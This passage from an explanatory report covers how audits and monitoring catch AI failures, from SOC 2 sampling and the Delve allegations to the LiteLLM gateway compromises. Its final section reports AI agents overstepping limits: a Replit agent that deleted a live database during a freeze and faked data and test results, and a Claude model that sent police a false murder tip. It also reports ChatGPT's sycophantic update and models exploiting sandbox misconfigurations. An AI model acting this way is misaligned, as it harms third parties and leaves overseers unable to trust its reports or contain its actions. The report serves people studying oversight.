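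The company decides which activities the system covers, assesses their risks and chooses controls. It must compare these controls with the 38 listed in the standard and justify any it excludes. One of the 38 concerns event logs. The company decides at which stages to keep these logs, but must keep them at least while the AI is in use. It must also decide what to monitor and measure, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results.

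The company then hires a certification body, which audits it in two stages. Auditors first read the documents to see whether the company is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the system. The company must correct any major failure before it receives a certificate, which lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a smaller check and do a fuller one before renewal.

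The certificate means that the management system meets the standard within the stated scope, not that any particular AI model or agent is accurate. If the company lists wrong account numbers as a serious risk but monitors only response times, an auditor should object. The auditor is less likely to notice the gap if the company never listed the risk.

In October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched another option, a certification for AI systems and agents that they call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A buyer would still need to know which failures the reviewers tested for.

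### What 25 alerts can show

A small random sample is quite good at revealing a control that has largely lapsed. Suppose the AI gateway produced several thousand alerts during the year and the auditor picks 25. If a share *p* of all the alerts went unreviewed, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^25

| Alerts that nobody reviewed | Chance that the sample contains one |
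|---|---|
| 1 percent | 22 percent |
| 5 percent | 72 percent |
| 10 percent | 93 percent |
| 25 percent | 99.9 percent |

If the analyst reviewed all 25 alerts in the sample, the auditor can be fairly sure that the company didn't ignore a quarter of its alerts. It may still have ignored 5 percent, because a sample of 25 would then include no ignored alerts more than a quarter of the time. The test also depends on what counts as a review. If the only evidence is that someone clicked "closed", the auditor can't tell whether anyone investigated the alert.

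A sample of alerts can't reveal an event that produced no alert. If an AI agent entered 50 wrong account numbers and no rule covered them, none of the 50 would be on the list of alerts, so the auditor would miss them even by reading every alert.

To check that a list of alerts is complete, auditors may watch an employee export it or compare totals. This can show that nobody deleted alerts before handing over the list, but not that the software raised every alert it should have. An auditor who sampled Copilot's audit log in July 2025 could have confirmed that the export was complete without noticing that Copilot had failed to record some of the files it opened.

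To find wrong account numbers, the auditor has to start from a different list, such as the database's own record of 10,000 changes. Even then, a sample of 25, which suits a routine procedure, would be far too small to find rare errors reliably. If 50 of the 10,000 changes were wrong, the sample would have only a 12 percent chance of including one. The auditor would need to check about 600 changes with suppliers to have a 95 percent chance.

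### Michael Power's argument in *The Audit Society*

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing changes the organizations it is supposed to observe. The book appeared after auditing had spread through British hospitals, schools, universities and local government. Auditors can't check most of the work in such large organizations, so they check the organization's system for controlling it. The organization then needs a control system that leaves evidence, and it changes its work to produce that evidence.

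Power describes two ways an audit can go wrong. Staff may keep the audit separate from the real work, which then changes little. This is a form of decoupling. Or the audit may come to dominate the work, and people come to value whatever they can document. In either case, outsiders take comfort from the audit without learning much about the quality of the work.

A clerk who phones suppliers to check changed bank details could face the second problem. Suppose she has two hours each afternoon and each call takes 10 minutes, so she makes 12 calls. The company then asks her to spend 5 minutes after each call filling in a form as evidence for the auditor. She now has time for only 8 calls, so the company catches fewer errors, although its audit file is much better.

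The form may still be worth the time, because without it the company might not notice for months that the clerk had changed jobs and the calls had stopped. Power's argument is weaker as a general claim about whether auditing does more harm than good, because he illustrates it with cases and doesn't compare how similar organizations perform with and without audits. He also applies it to many kinds of checking, from financial audits to assessments of teaching, which may differ in how easily people can satisfy them on paper. An auditor who phones suppliers, for example, checks the account numbers directly, so tidy forms don't affect the result.

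### The allegations against Delve

Power assumed that auditors at least examine the evidence. In March 2026, an anonymous customer of Delve, a startup that sells audit preparation software, accused it of helping companies obtain reports without real checks. The customer, writing as DeepDelver, made the accusations in *Delve* (2026) after comparing experiences with other customers.

Many companies publish a "trust page" that lists their security measures. DeepDelver alleges that Delve gave a customer a completed page at first login, before the customer had done any compliance work. The page listed a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, and exercises in recovering lost data. According to DeepDelver, the customer never did either, and the list was the same after the customer had finished Delve's process. Delve's software also allegedly offered ready-made minutes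 of board meetings that had not taken place and a risk assessment with the same ten risks for every customer.

The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms signed them without proper testing. It rests partly on a leaked spreadsheet linking to customers' reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an analysis found nearly identical text in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors. The auditors' conclusions were identical in all 259 Type II reports, with the same word missing. DeepDelver also alleges that some conclusions existed before the examination period ended.

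Delve denies the accusations. In a March 20 response summarized by TechInformed, it said that it doesn't conduct audits or issue "fake" SOC 2 reports, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions, and that customers can bring their own auditor. According to IANS, it described the allegedly fabricated evidence as standard templates. On March 24, it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests.

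Matching text alone doesn't settle the dispute. Auditors use standard wording for their opinions, so honest reports should have a lot in common, and a repeated mistake may show only that the reports started from the same template. Conclusions written before the end of the audit period would be much harder to explain, as would identical tests and results at companies that work in different ways.

According to DeepDelver, the customer also knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it lacked time to rewrite them, and it used the trust page to win business. It had negotiated Delve's price down from $15,000 to $6,000, with certification to ISO 27001, a security standard, and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. If this account is accurate, the customer had reason to doubt that anyone would do all the promised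 work.

Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that backed Delve, had dropped the company by April, The Tech (2026) reports. That was a business decision, not a finding about the reports. On May 21, Chio (2026) wrote in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the allegations "remain unproven". Chio, who runs a company that sells software for assessing vendors, criticizes reliance on SOC 2 reports whatever the outcome for Delve. Delve reportedly handled certification for LiteLLM, which makes an AI gateway, so the customers at risk include those who bought monitoring software.

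The AICPA responded to the allegations with a notice promising to act against members if the auditors involved had broken professional standards or lacked a license, according to Pearlman's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*. The AICPA also runs a peer review program, in which outside accountants examine a firm's work once every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Pearlman, who works for a company that sells vendor-risk software, points out that a new firm's first review is not ordinarily due until 18 months after it enrolls. Until then, the firm can truthfully advertise that it is enrolled even though nobody has reviewed its work.

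In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers to look harder at firms that produce many SOC 2 reports. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, says an examination is "nonconforming", meaning it fails professional standards, when the firm uses identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests that ignore each client's own risks. Reviewers who see signs of this may compare about five reports from different partners at the firm, because a copied report can look fine on its own. The guidance is a general standard, and the AICPA did not present it as a ruling on Delve.

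### New York City's bias audits

An audit requirement can also fail because few companies submit to it. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains that an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. DCWP began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

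The employer must use an independent auditor, who compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

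For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6 percent, and the required notices from 13, or 3.3 percent. These are not compliance rates, because an employer with no audit on its website may not use the kind of tool the law covers, may have used its wide discretion to decide that its tool falls outside the law, or may be breaking the law.

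Nearly all the audits the investigators found reported ratios above 0.80. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also have stopped using a tool or decided they didn't need to publish the audit. The 18 reports are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general, much as a log is weak evidence about sessions that bypassed it.

New York State's Comptroller audited how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, and published the results in December 2025. AI Audits USA and RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) both report that DCWP found one compliance problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. These instances of potential non-compliance don't establish that 17 companies broke the law.

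DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and found inaccurate compliance reviews. DCWP had particular difficulty when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a summary of the findings reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). A system that relies on companies to identify themselves has this weakness. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

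### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses and pays its auditor. Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, the rules already limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same factory and let the regulator bar auditors who filed false reports.

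The safeguards had not made the reports reliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors apparently skipped some measurements. The regulator didn't trust the reports and barely examined them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories over two years. They randomly placed 233 in a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

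- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements without warning the factory.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

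The researchers also had engineers check some factories under the old system. Auditors had falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit in 29 percent of audits at these factories. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings. Under the reformed system, false passes were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80 percent.

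Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms, with the same training and equipment, reported more honestly under the reformed incentives. The reform is therefore unlikely to have worked just by attracting better auditors.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. The largest reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties from the regulator. Honest reports gave them a reason to clean up because the regulator was likely to act on the results.

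The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. The four parts were introduced together, except for the accuracy bonus, and Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. An auditor with a higher fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements. Repeating them would give auditors little incentive to report accurately if factories could keep hiring lenient ones. There is some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus itself helped.

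### Flaws that a different payer would not fix

Changing auditors' incentives in Gujarat reduced pollution, which should not have happened if auditing were only a ritual, as the bleakest reading of Power suggests. The result shows that an audit can reduce harm when auditors measure the right thing and report it honestly, and a regulator acts on their reports. It also helps separate problems with auditors' incentives from problems with what they examine.

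| Problem | Would central assignment, central payment and repeat checks help? |
|---|---|
| An auditor reports a test that nobody performed | Yes |
| An auditor ignores late alert reviews to keep a client | Yes |
| A sample of 25 is too small to find rare errors | Only if the fee pays for a larger sample |
| The company leaves its AI agent out of the scope | No, unless someone else sets the scope |
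| A wrong account number never produced an alert | No, unless the auditor samples record changes instead |

Gujarat's auditors measured what came out of the chimneys and waste pipes, whereas a SOC 2 auditor who samples alert reviews checks whether staff followed a procedure. Better incentives would make the SOC 2 auditor report more honestly, but the report would still cover the procedure and not the account numbers.

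Applying the whole reform to SOC 2 would be difficult. A government could order Gujarat's factories to accept an assigned auditor, but SOC 2 is voluntary, so companies could switch to another certificate. Repeat checks would be easier to introduce. Peer reviewers already examine auditors' files, but Gujarat's engineers went back to the factory and took new measurements. A second auditor of an AI agent could likewise draw a new sample of supplier changes and phone the suppliers.

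## The LiteLLM gateway compromises of 2026

A monitoring product brings risks of its own. In 2026, LiteLLM, a widely used open-source AI gateway, put its users' credentials at risk three times, once through a logging fault and twice through malicious releases.

### Why a gateway holds so many keys

Model providers identify and bill their customers by API key. Without a gateway, every application that calls a model needs a copy of a provider's key. A gateway receives the applications' requests, attaches the right provider key, and forwards them to the provider. An administrator can give each team a separate gateway key, with its own budget and permissions, without sharing the provider keys.

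*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, explains that LiteLLM's gateway keeps the provider keys in its database, so an attacker who breaks into that one server gets the keys to every AI account it uses. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* gives the same reason for calling an attack on a gateway especially severe. Traffic also passes through the server, so if a company's agent updates supplier records, an attacker who controls the gateway could read the suppliers' letters, including bank details.

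Some companies leave their gateways unsecured. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Wiz of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the public internet. Nearly 1 in 10 accepted a default master key or required no login. The scan did not cover gateways inside private networks, which are harder to attack.

### Credentials in the logs

The incident that LiteLLM reported on March 18 came from the monitoring itself. Customers can add their own filters to the gateway. If a filter returned the whole request as its result, the gateway could log the request's headers, including API keys in plain text. The keys could appear in spend logs, which some administrators could read, and in traces, which anyone with access to the company's tracing system could read.

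Customers whose filters didn't return the whole request were not affected, and the keys did not become public. But requests kept working, so no error warned users. LiteLLM gives the duration as "unknown". A company that sent its traces to more systems would have spread the keys further.

In August, a developer changed LiteLLM's gateway to mask credentials in its notes on failed requests, but a mistake in the change made the notes roughly double in size with every retry. In September, while another component was down, the growing notes repeatedly caused one large customer's gateways to run out of memory, and thousands of AI requests passing through them failed.

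### The two versions of March 24

Python developers usually install LiteLLM from PyPI, a public library of software packages. On March 24, attackers published two malicious versions there. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions searched a computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, then sent them to a server unaffiliated with LiteLLM.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists three causes. The company's build system ran a security scanner called Trivy without specifying a version, so it used one that attackers had tampered with. The scanner shared an environment with the steps that published releases. That environment also held long-lived publishing passwords, which the attackers stole and used to upload their own versions of LiteLLM.

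The compromise was discovered because a computer crashed. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that an engineer's machine ran out of memory soon after the package was installed, because the malware accidentally kept starting new copies of itself. Trend Micro's *your ai stack just handed over your root keys* argues that nobody would have noticed if the attackers had written better code. Somebody might still have traced the stolen credentials back to LiteLLM, but probably much later.

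### Forty minutes or nearly three hours

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, from 10:39 UTC until PyPI quarantined them. *LITELLM BACKDOOR*, an anonymous web page, instead puts the quarantine at 13:25, which would mean they were available for 2 hours and 46 minutes. Rogerio, in *A Note on the LiteLLM Vulnerability*, written for the AI monitoring company LangWatch, says "several hours" and adds that someone identified the malicious file at 11:28. If that time is right, the 40-minute figure is hard to accept, because it puts the quarantine at about 11:19, nine minutes before the file was identified.

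Neither source is strong, but the difference between them is large enough to matter. In October, people downloaded another malicious version about 49,000 times, according to Wiz's count in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). PyPI offered that version for 104 minutes, so the rate was about 470 downloads a minute. At that rate, there would be about 19,000 downloads in 40 minutes and about 78,000 in 166 minutes.

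The quarantine time also determines which installations a company needs to check. LiteLLM's search scripts cover 8:00 to 12:44 UTC by default. If the quarantine came at 13:25, a company that kept those hours would have missed everything installed in the last 41 minutes. LiteLLM's written advice is to treat any installation up to 16:00 as suspect, since LiteLLM and PyPI had finished deleting the packages by then. Companies should search that whole period.

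### What the March attackers took

Companies struggled to work out whether the attack had reached them. On August 11, the security company CloudSEK published an estimate based on stolen data that the attackers had left publicly accessible. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) reports that the estimate covered more than 2,500 organizations and about 434,000 build pipelines, the automated systems that assemble and test software. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) states more cautiously that the releases "may have exposed" the organizations' credentials. Exposure causes no harm if a credential is replaced before anyone uses it.

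Mercor, a startup that recruits specialists to help train AI models, linked a breach of its systems to the March compromise, and people whose data it held took legal action. Even when attackers get in through a gateway, the damage also depends on what the stolen credentials give access to and how quickly the company replaces them.

Investigators later tied the March attack to the hacking group TeamPCP. Martin reports that Australian police have charged two men they accuse of belonging to the group.

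### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM replaced the exposed keys, paused releases and brought in two outside security firms, Google's Mandiant and Veria Labs. On March 30 it announced a new release pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff describe the plan, which addressed all three causes. The company would run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, replace stored publishing passwords with short-lived credentials, and pin its build tools to specific versions.

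It would also sign its releases cryptographically, so users could check where a package came from. If attackers again stole a publishing password and uploaded their own version, the signature would be missing or wrong.

### The signed release of October 21

The next attack began with another leaked key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to May 27, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The company quickly noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

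The platform's agents needed access to LiteLLM's code on GitHub to propose changes. LiteLLM had given them a credential belonging to the owner of its whole GitHub organization. On October 10, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform, took that credential, and then obtained two engineers' credentials.

The attacker first tried to redirect the release system through an ordinary change request and failed to get approval. The attacker then used the owner's credential to switch off the restrictions. Publishing a release normally also requires approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to get fixes out faster, so that any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker used one stolen credential to start a release and another to approve it.

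LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC. The company found out shortly before 13:00 and froze the PyPI release by 13:23. Removing the Docker images, which are packaged copies ready to run on a server, took until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access.

This malware also took the provider keys from the gateway's database, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Martin reports that no organization had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26. The 49,000 downloads overstate the number of victims, since one company's build system can download a package many times.

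| Incident | Who was at risk | Who was not affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 18, logging fault | Customers whose own filters returned the whole request | Other customers |
| March 24, two malicious versions | People who installed LiteLLM from PyPI that day without fixing an older version, sometimes as part of another package | Users of LiteLLM's cloud service, its official Docker image, older versions or the source code on GitHub |
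| October 21, one malicious version | People who installed 1.107.0 from PyPI or ran an affected Docker image | Users of older versions and of the private enterprise release |

The official Docker image was safe in March but not in October. Cornelißen lists "latest" and "main-stable" among the labels that pointed to malicious images, so a customer who chose the stable version could still have received the malware.

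### Why the March changes did not prevent October

The signature on version 1.107.0 was valid because the package had come from LiteLLM's pipeline. A signature can reveal that an outsider uploaded or altered a package, but it can't show that the code was harmless when the pipeline signed it. Separate environments kept a bad scanner away from the publishing step, but the owner of the GitHub organization could still change the release system's rules.

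On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". In the later account, the controls were much less independent, because the unrevoked key led to the owner's credential, which could switch off the other controls. Jensen and Wang say that the attacker could also have removed the requirement for approval from the office device if LiteLLM had not already relaxed it. They believe the attacker used separate accounts to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit logs.

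The attacker still left traces. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) reports that the security company Socket found credential-stealing jobs that had run in LiteLLM's GitHub repository 11 days before the release. Socket published its finding two days after the release. An earlier alert on those jobs could have stopped the attack if it had reached someone with the authority to revoke the owner's credential.

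LiteLLM has since set out to revoke every credential in its internal systems. In November it stopped signing releases with a stored key, so attackers have no signing key to steal, but a hijacked pipeline could still sign a malicious version. The security firm Trail of Bits has also reviewed LiteLLM's code, and LiteLLM is releasing the resulting fixes.

### What its certificates could show

On March 30, LiteLLM announced that it would seek new SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification with the compliance company Vanta and independent auditors. Delve, the startup accused of helping companies obtain reports without real checks, had reportedly handled the earlier certification. LiteLLM published an updated SOC 2 report on September 8, six weeks before the October release.

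A sound report could have shown that staff usually revoked exposed keys and followed the rules for approving releases. It couldn't have covered the approval rule that LiteLLM relaxed in October, after the report came out. The master key had been exposed since May, so an auditor might have found it, but a small sample can easily miss a single lapse, and a ticket marked "done" could have hidden it. The surest check would have been to test whether the old key still worked.

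The October attack therefore suggests that customers shouldn't use a SOC 2 report to predict whether the next release will be safe. It is only weak evidence that the auditors did poor work.

### Central keys or scattered ones

Companies that avoid gateways still have to store their providers' keys, usually across many applications, configuration files and laptops. The October attack began with a key in a stray file. A gateway lets an administrator revoke a team's access or cap its spending in one place, without finding every copy of a provider's key.

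Suppose a company has 100 applications, each with its own provider key. Each key has a 2 percent chance of leaking in a year, and a leak costs $50,000, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. With a gateway, the applications use gateway keys instead. These leak just as often, but spending caps and quick revocation reduce the cost to $5,000 per leak, so the expected loss falls to $10,000 a year. But if an attacker compromises the gateway, all 100 provider keys leak at once, and the company loses $5 million.

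| Yearly chance that an attacker compromises the gateway | Expected loss with the gateway | Expected loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| 1.8 percent | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 percent | $160,000 | $100,000 |

The company can improve these odds by limiting what each provider key can do and spend. If that reduced the cost of a compromised gateway to $2 million, the gateway would be worth having as long as the yearly risk of compromise was no more than 4.5 percent. A risk register that lists only the gateway's benefits omits this potential cost.

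Companies can also wait before installing new versions. A two-day delay would have avoided all three malicious releases, but a longer one also delays bug fixes. FutureSearch, whose engineer had raised the alarm in March, began staying a release or two behind, partly because of that experience. It later deployed an old version with a fault that LiteLLM's developers had fixed three weeks earlier. The fault affected FutureSearch's billing software, which found no cost data, logged that fact and exited without raising an error.

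## What monitoring did in documented AI failures

Five AI failures from 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence of what monitoring does in practice. An AI coding agent deleted a company's live database. The consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report with invented references. An Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool went down after engineers reportedly let Amazon's Kiro coding agent work without supervision. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to the police. OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, then withdrew it within days.

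The table covers the same six questions for each case. "Not documented" means only that public accounts don't include the answer, so the company may have had excellent monitoring or none.

| | Replit agent | Deloitte report | Kiro agent | False police tip | ChatGPT update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was monitored? | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented, apart from how many staff used Kiro | Anthropic kept transcripts of its tests | Early use, internal signals and user feedback |
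| What did the record show? | Not documented | Not documented | Not public | The full text of the tip | The model was too eager to please |
| Who noticed? | The user | An outside academic | Not documented | Anthropic | OpenAI, partly from user feedback |
| After how long? | Not documented (day 9 of the user's test) | About a month after publication | Not documented | 72 days | About three days |
| What stopped or limited the harm? | The user restored the data | Deloitte corrected the report | Not documented | A police spam filter | OpenAI restored the earlier version |
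| Did anyone rely on the monitoring beforehand? | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

Given the last row, these cases can't show how often companies mistake monitoring for control. They are more useful for distinguishing four kinds of failure. In a permission failure, an AI system can do something it shouldn't be able to. In a testing failure, nobody finds a fault before people depend on the result. In a detection failure, nobody notices the harm in time. In a response failure, somebody notices but acts too slowly or does the wrong thing. Better monitoring mainly helps prevent detection failures.

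### Agents with permission to do damage

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing an AI agent from Replit, which sells tools for building software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent changed live systems without authorization and wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent such changes. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin discovered the deletion himself on the ninth day of his test.

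The freeze was an instruction to the agent, which could still delete the database. Removing the agent's access to live data would have prevented the deletion whether or not it followed instructions.

According to NDTV, Lemkin also complained that the agent had covered up faults with fake data and reports and misrepresented the results of software tests. After the deletion, the agent told him that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back, according to a blog post by Vanlightly. A dashboard built from the agent's own summaries would have repeated these errors, so a company needs at least one record that doesn't depend on the agent, such as the database's change log.

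Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He promised a refund and an investigation, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. He didn't mention monitoring in his statement, so it doesn't show whether Replit would have noticed the deletion without Lemkin.

The Kiro case also involved excessive access, but accounts of it conflict. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarizes a Financial Times report about a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. The newspaper relied on four unnamed sources, one of whom said that engineers "let the AI [agent] resolve an issue without intervention". AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it.

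Amazon replied that "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured access, had caused the disruption, not AI. It said the disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false".

Both accounts of the December incident could be true. An engineer may have given the agent too much access, and the agent may then have broken something while nobody supervised it. Amazon argues that the same misconfiguration could cause trouble with any developer tool or manual change. That is true of the access, but a person about to make a drastic change to a live system might stop to ask a colleague. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the misconfigured access, and the unnamed sources may have had their own motives.

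Neither account includes who noticed the problem or when. The 13 hours would include noticing it, finding the cause and repairing it, so they are not a detection time. The lack of customer inquiries doesn't show how long detection took either, since AWS may have noticed at once, or few people may have been using the tool.

Amazon's leaders set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro among staff and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A team could have met that goal while its agents had far too much access.

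After the interruption, Amazon required a second person to review access to live systems. This is a preventive control, like Replit's separate databases. Both fit the GAO's advice to consider prevention first, which is especially sensible when an agent can do damage before anyone reads an alert.

### References that nobody looked up

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by Deloitte Australia that cost the department about 440,000 Australian dollars. The report reviewed the system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations to look for work. It cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

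Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors, and newspapers reported them in August. Rudge told the Associated Press that October that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing its use of an OpenAI model and agreed to return the last installment of its fee. The department said the corrections did not change the report's recommendations.

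Public accounts don't describe how Deloitte monitored its use of AI. Even a complete log would have helped only a little, because an invented reference looks like a real one until someone looks it up. Checking 100 references at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours, a small part of the work on a report at this price.

This was therefore mainly a testing failure. Deloitte and the department both had the finished text before publication, and neither caught the invented references. Rudge could find them because the report was public. If Deloitte had written it for a private company, the only readers might have been people with no reason to know which books Rudge's colleague had written.

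### A false murder tip that went unread for 72 days

The false police tip is the clearest example of a detection failure, because Anthropic had a complete record of what its model did. Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police page with a form for tips about an unsolved killing.

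ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. In the message, the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

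The first failure was that Anthropic gave the model access to the live internet without barring it from sending forms. It did bar the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or submitting "anything destructive".

Anthropic found the tip on September 28. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) explains that the company had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving lower-risk ones, including this one, until last. That order was reasonable because its models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. But nothing flagged the tip, so it went unnoticed for 72 days even though the transcript was complete.

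The police also had a record. The tip was in the website's database, and the email about it was in a spam folder. Both organizations stored the false statement for ten weeks without knowing about it.

Anthropic ended the test on the day it found the tip, but the police say they heard about it only on October 7, nine days later. Anthropic gives the date as October 8 and says it told them as soon as it finished its technical review. The police called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable".

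Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Novaknown argues that the impact was minimal because the spam filter caught the tip, not because of anything Anthropic had built. That fairly explains what stopped the tip, but even if it had been forwarded, it would probably have done little more than take up some of the detectives' time, because it named no suspect and gave them nobody to call. A more specific false tip could have done real damage, and since the police haven't explained why this one went to spam, nobody can be sure that the filter would stop the next one.

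The delay may have mattered more for later tests. Novaknown, citing press reports, says Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. If someone had read the July transcript within a few days, Anthropic might have restricted form submissions before August.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip as one of several cases with "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". A company that trusted its logs too much would have kept the internet connection and promised to read its logs sooner. Anthropic also built tools that blocked every case in the report in testing.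 This is a good start, but known cases are easier to block than new ones.

### Problems that monitoring caught early

Monitoring worked much better in OpenAI's withdrawal of the ChatGPT update, which the company describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Over the weekend it watched early use, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

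OpenAI could act quickly because it had a working earlier version and staff with the authority to restore it, so the last step of the detection chain was likely to succeed. But user feedback was one of the signals, and OpenAI doesn't say how long it would have taken to notice the problem without it. Restoring the old model couldn't undo the effects of any bad advice that people had already followed.

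The release itself was a testing failure. OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the numbers and went ahead. The good numbers reassured OpenAI much as a green dashboard could, and OpenAI corrected the mistake through monitoring after the release.

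Monitoring has also found weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone outside a company. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests to look for models that had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Anthropic found no escapes where it had used its own sandbox tools. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had exploited, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere, so Anthropic had a chance to fix them first.

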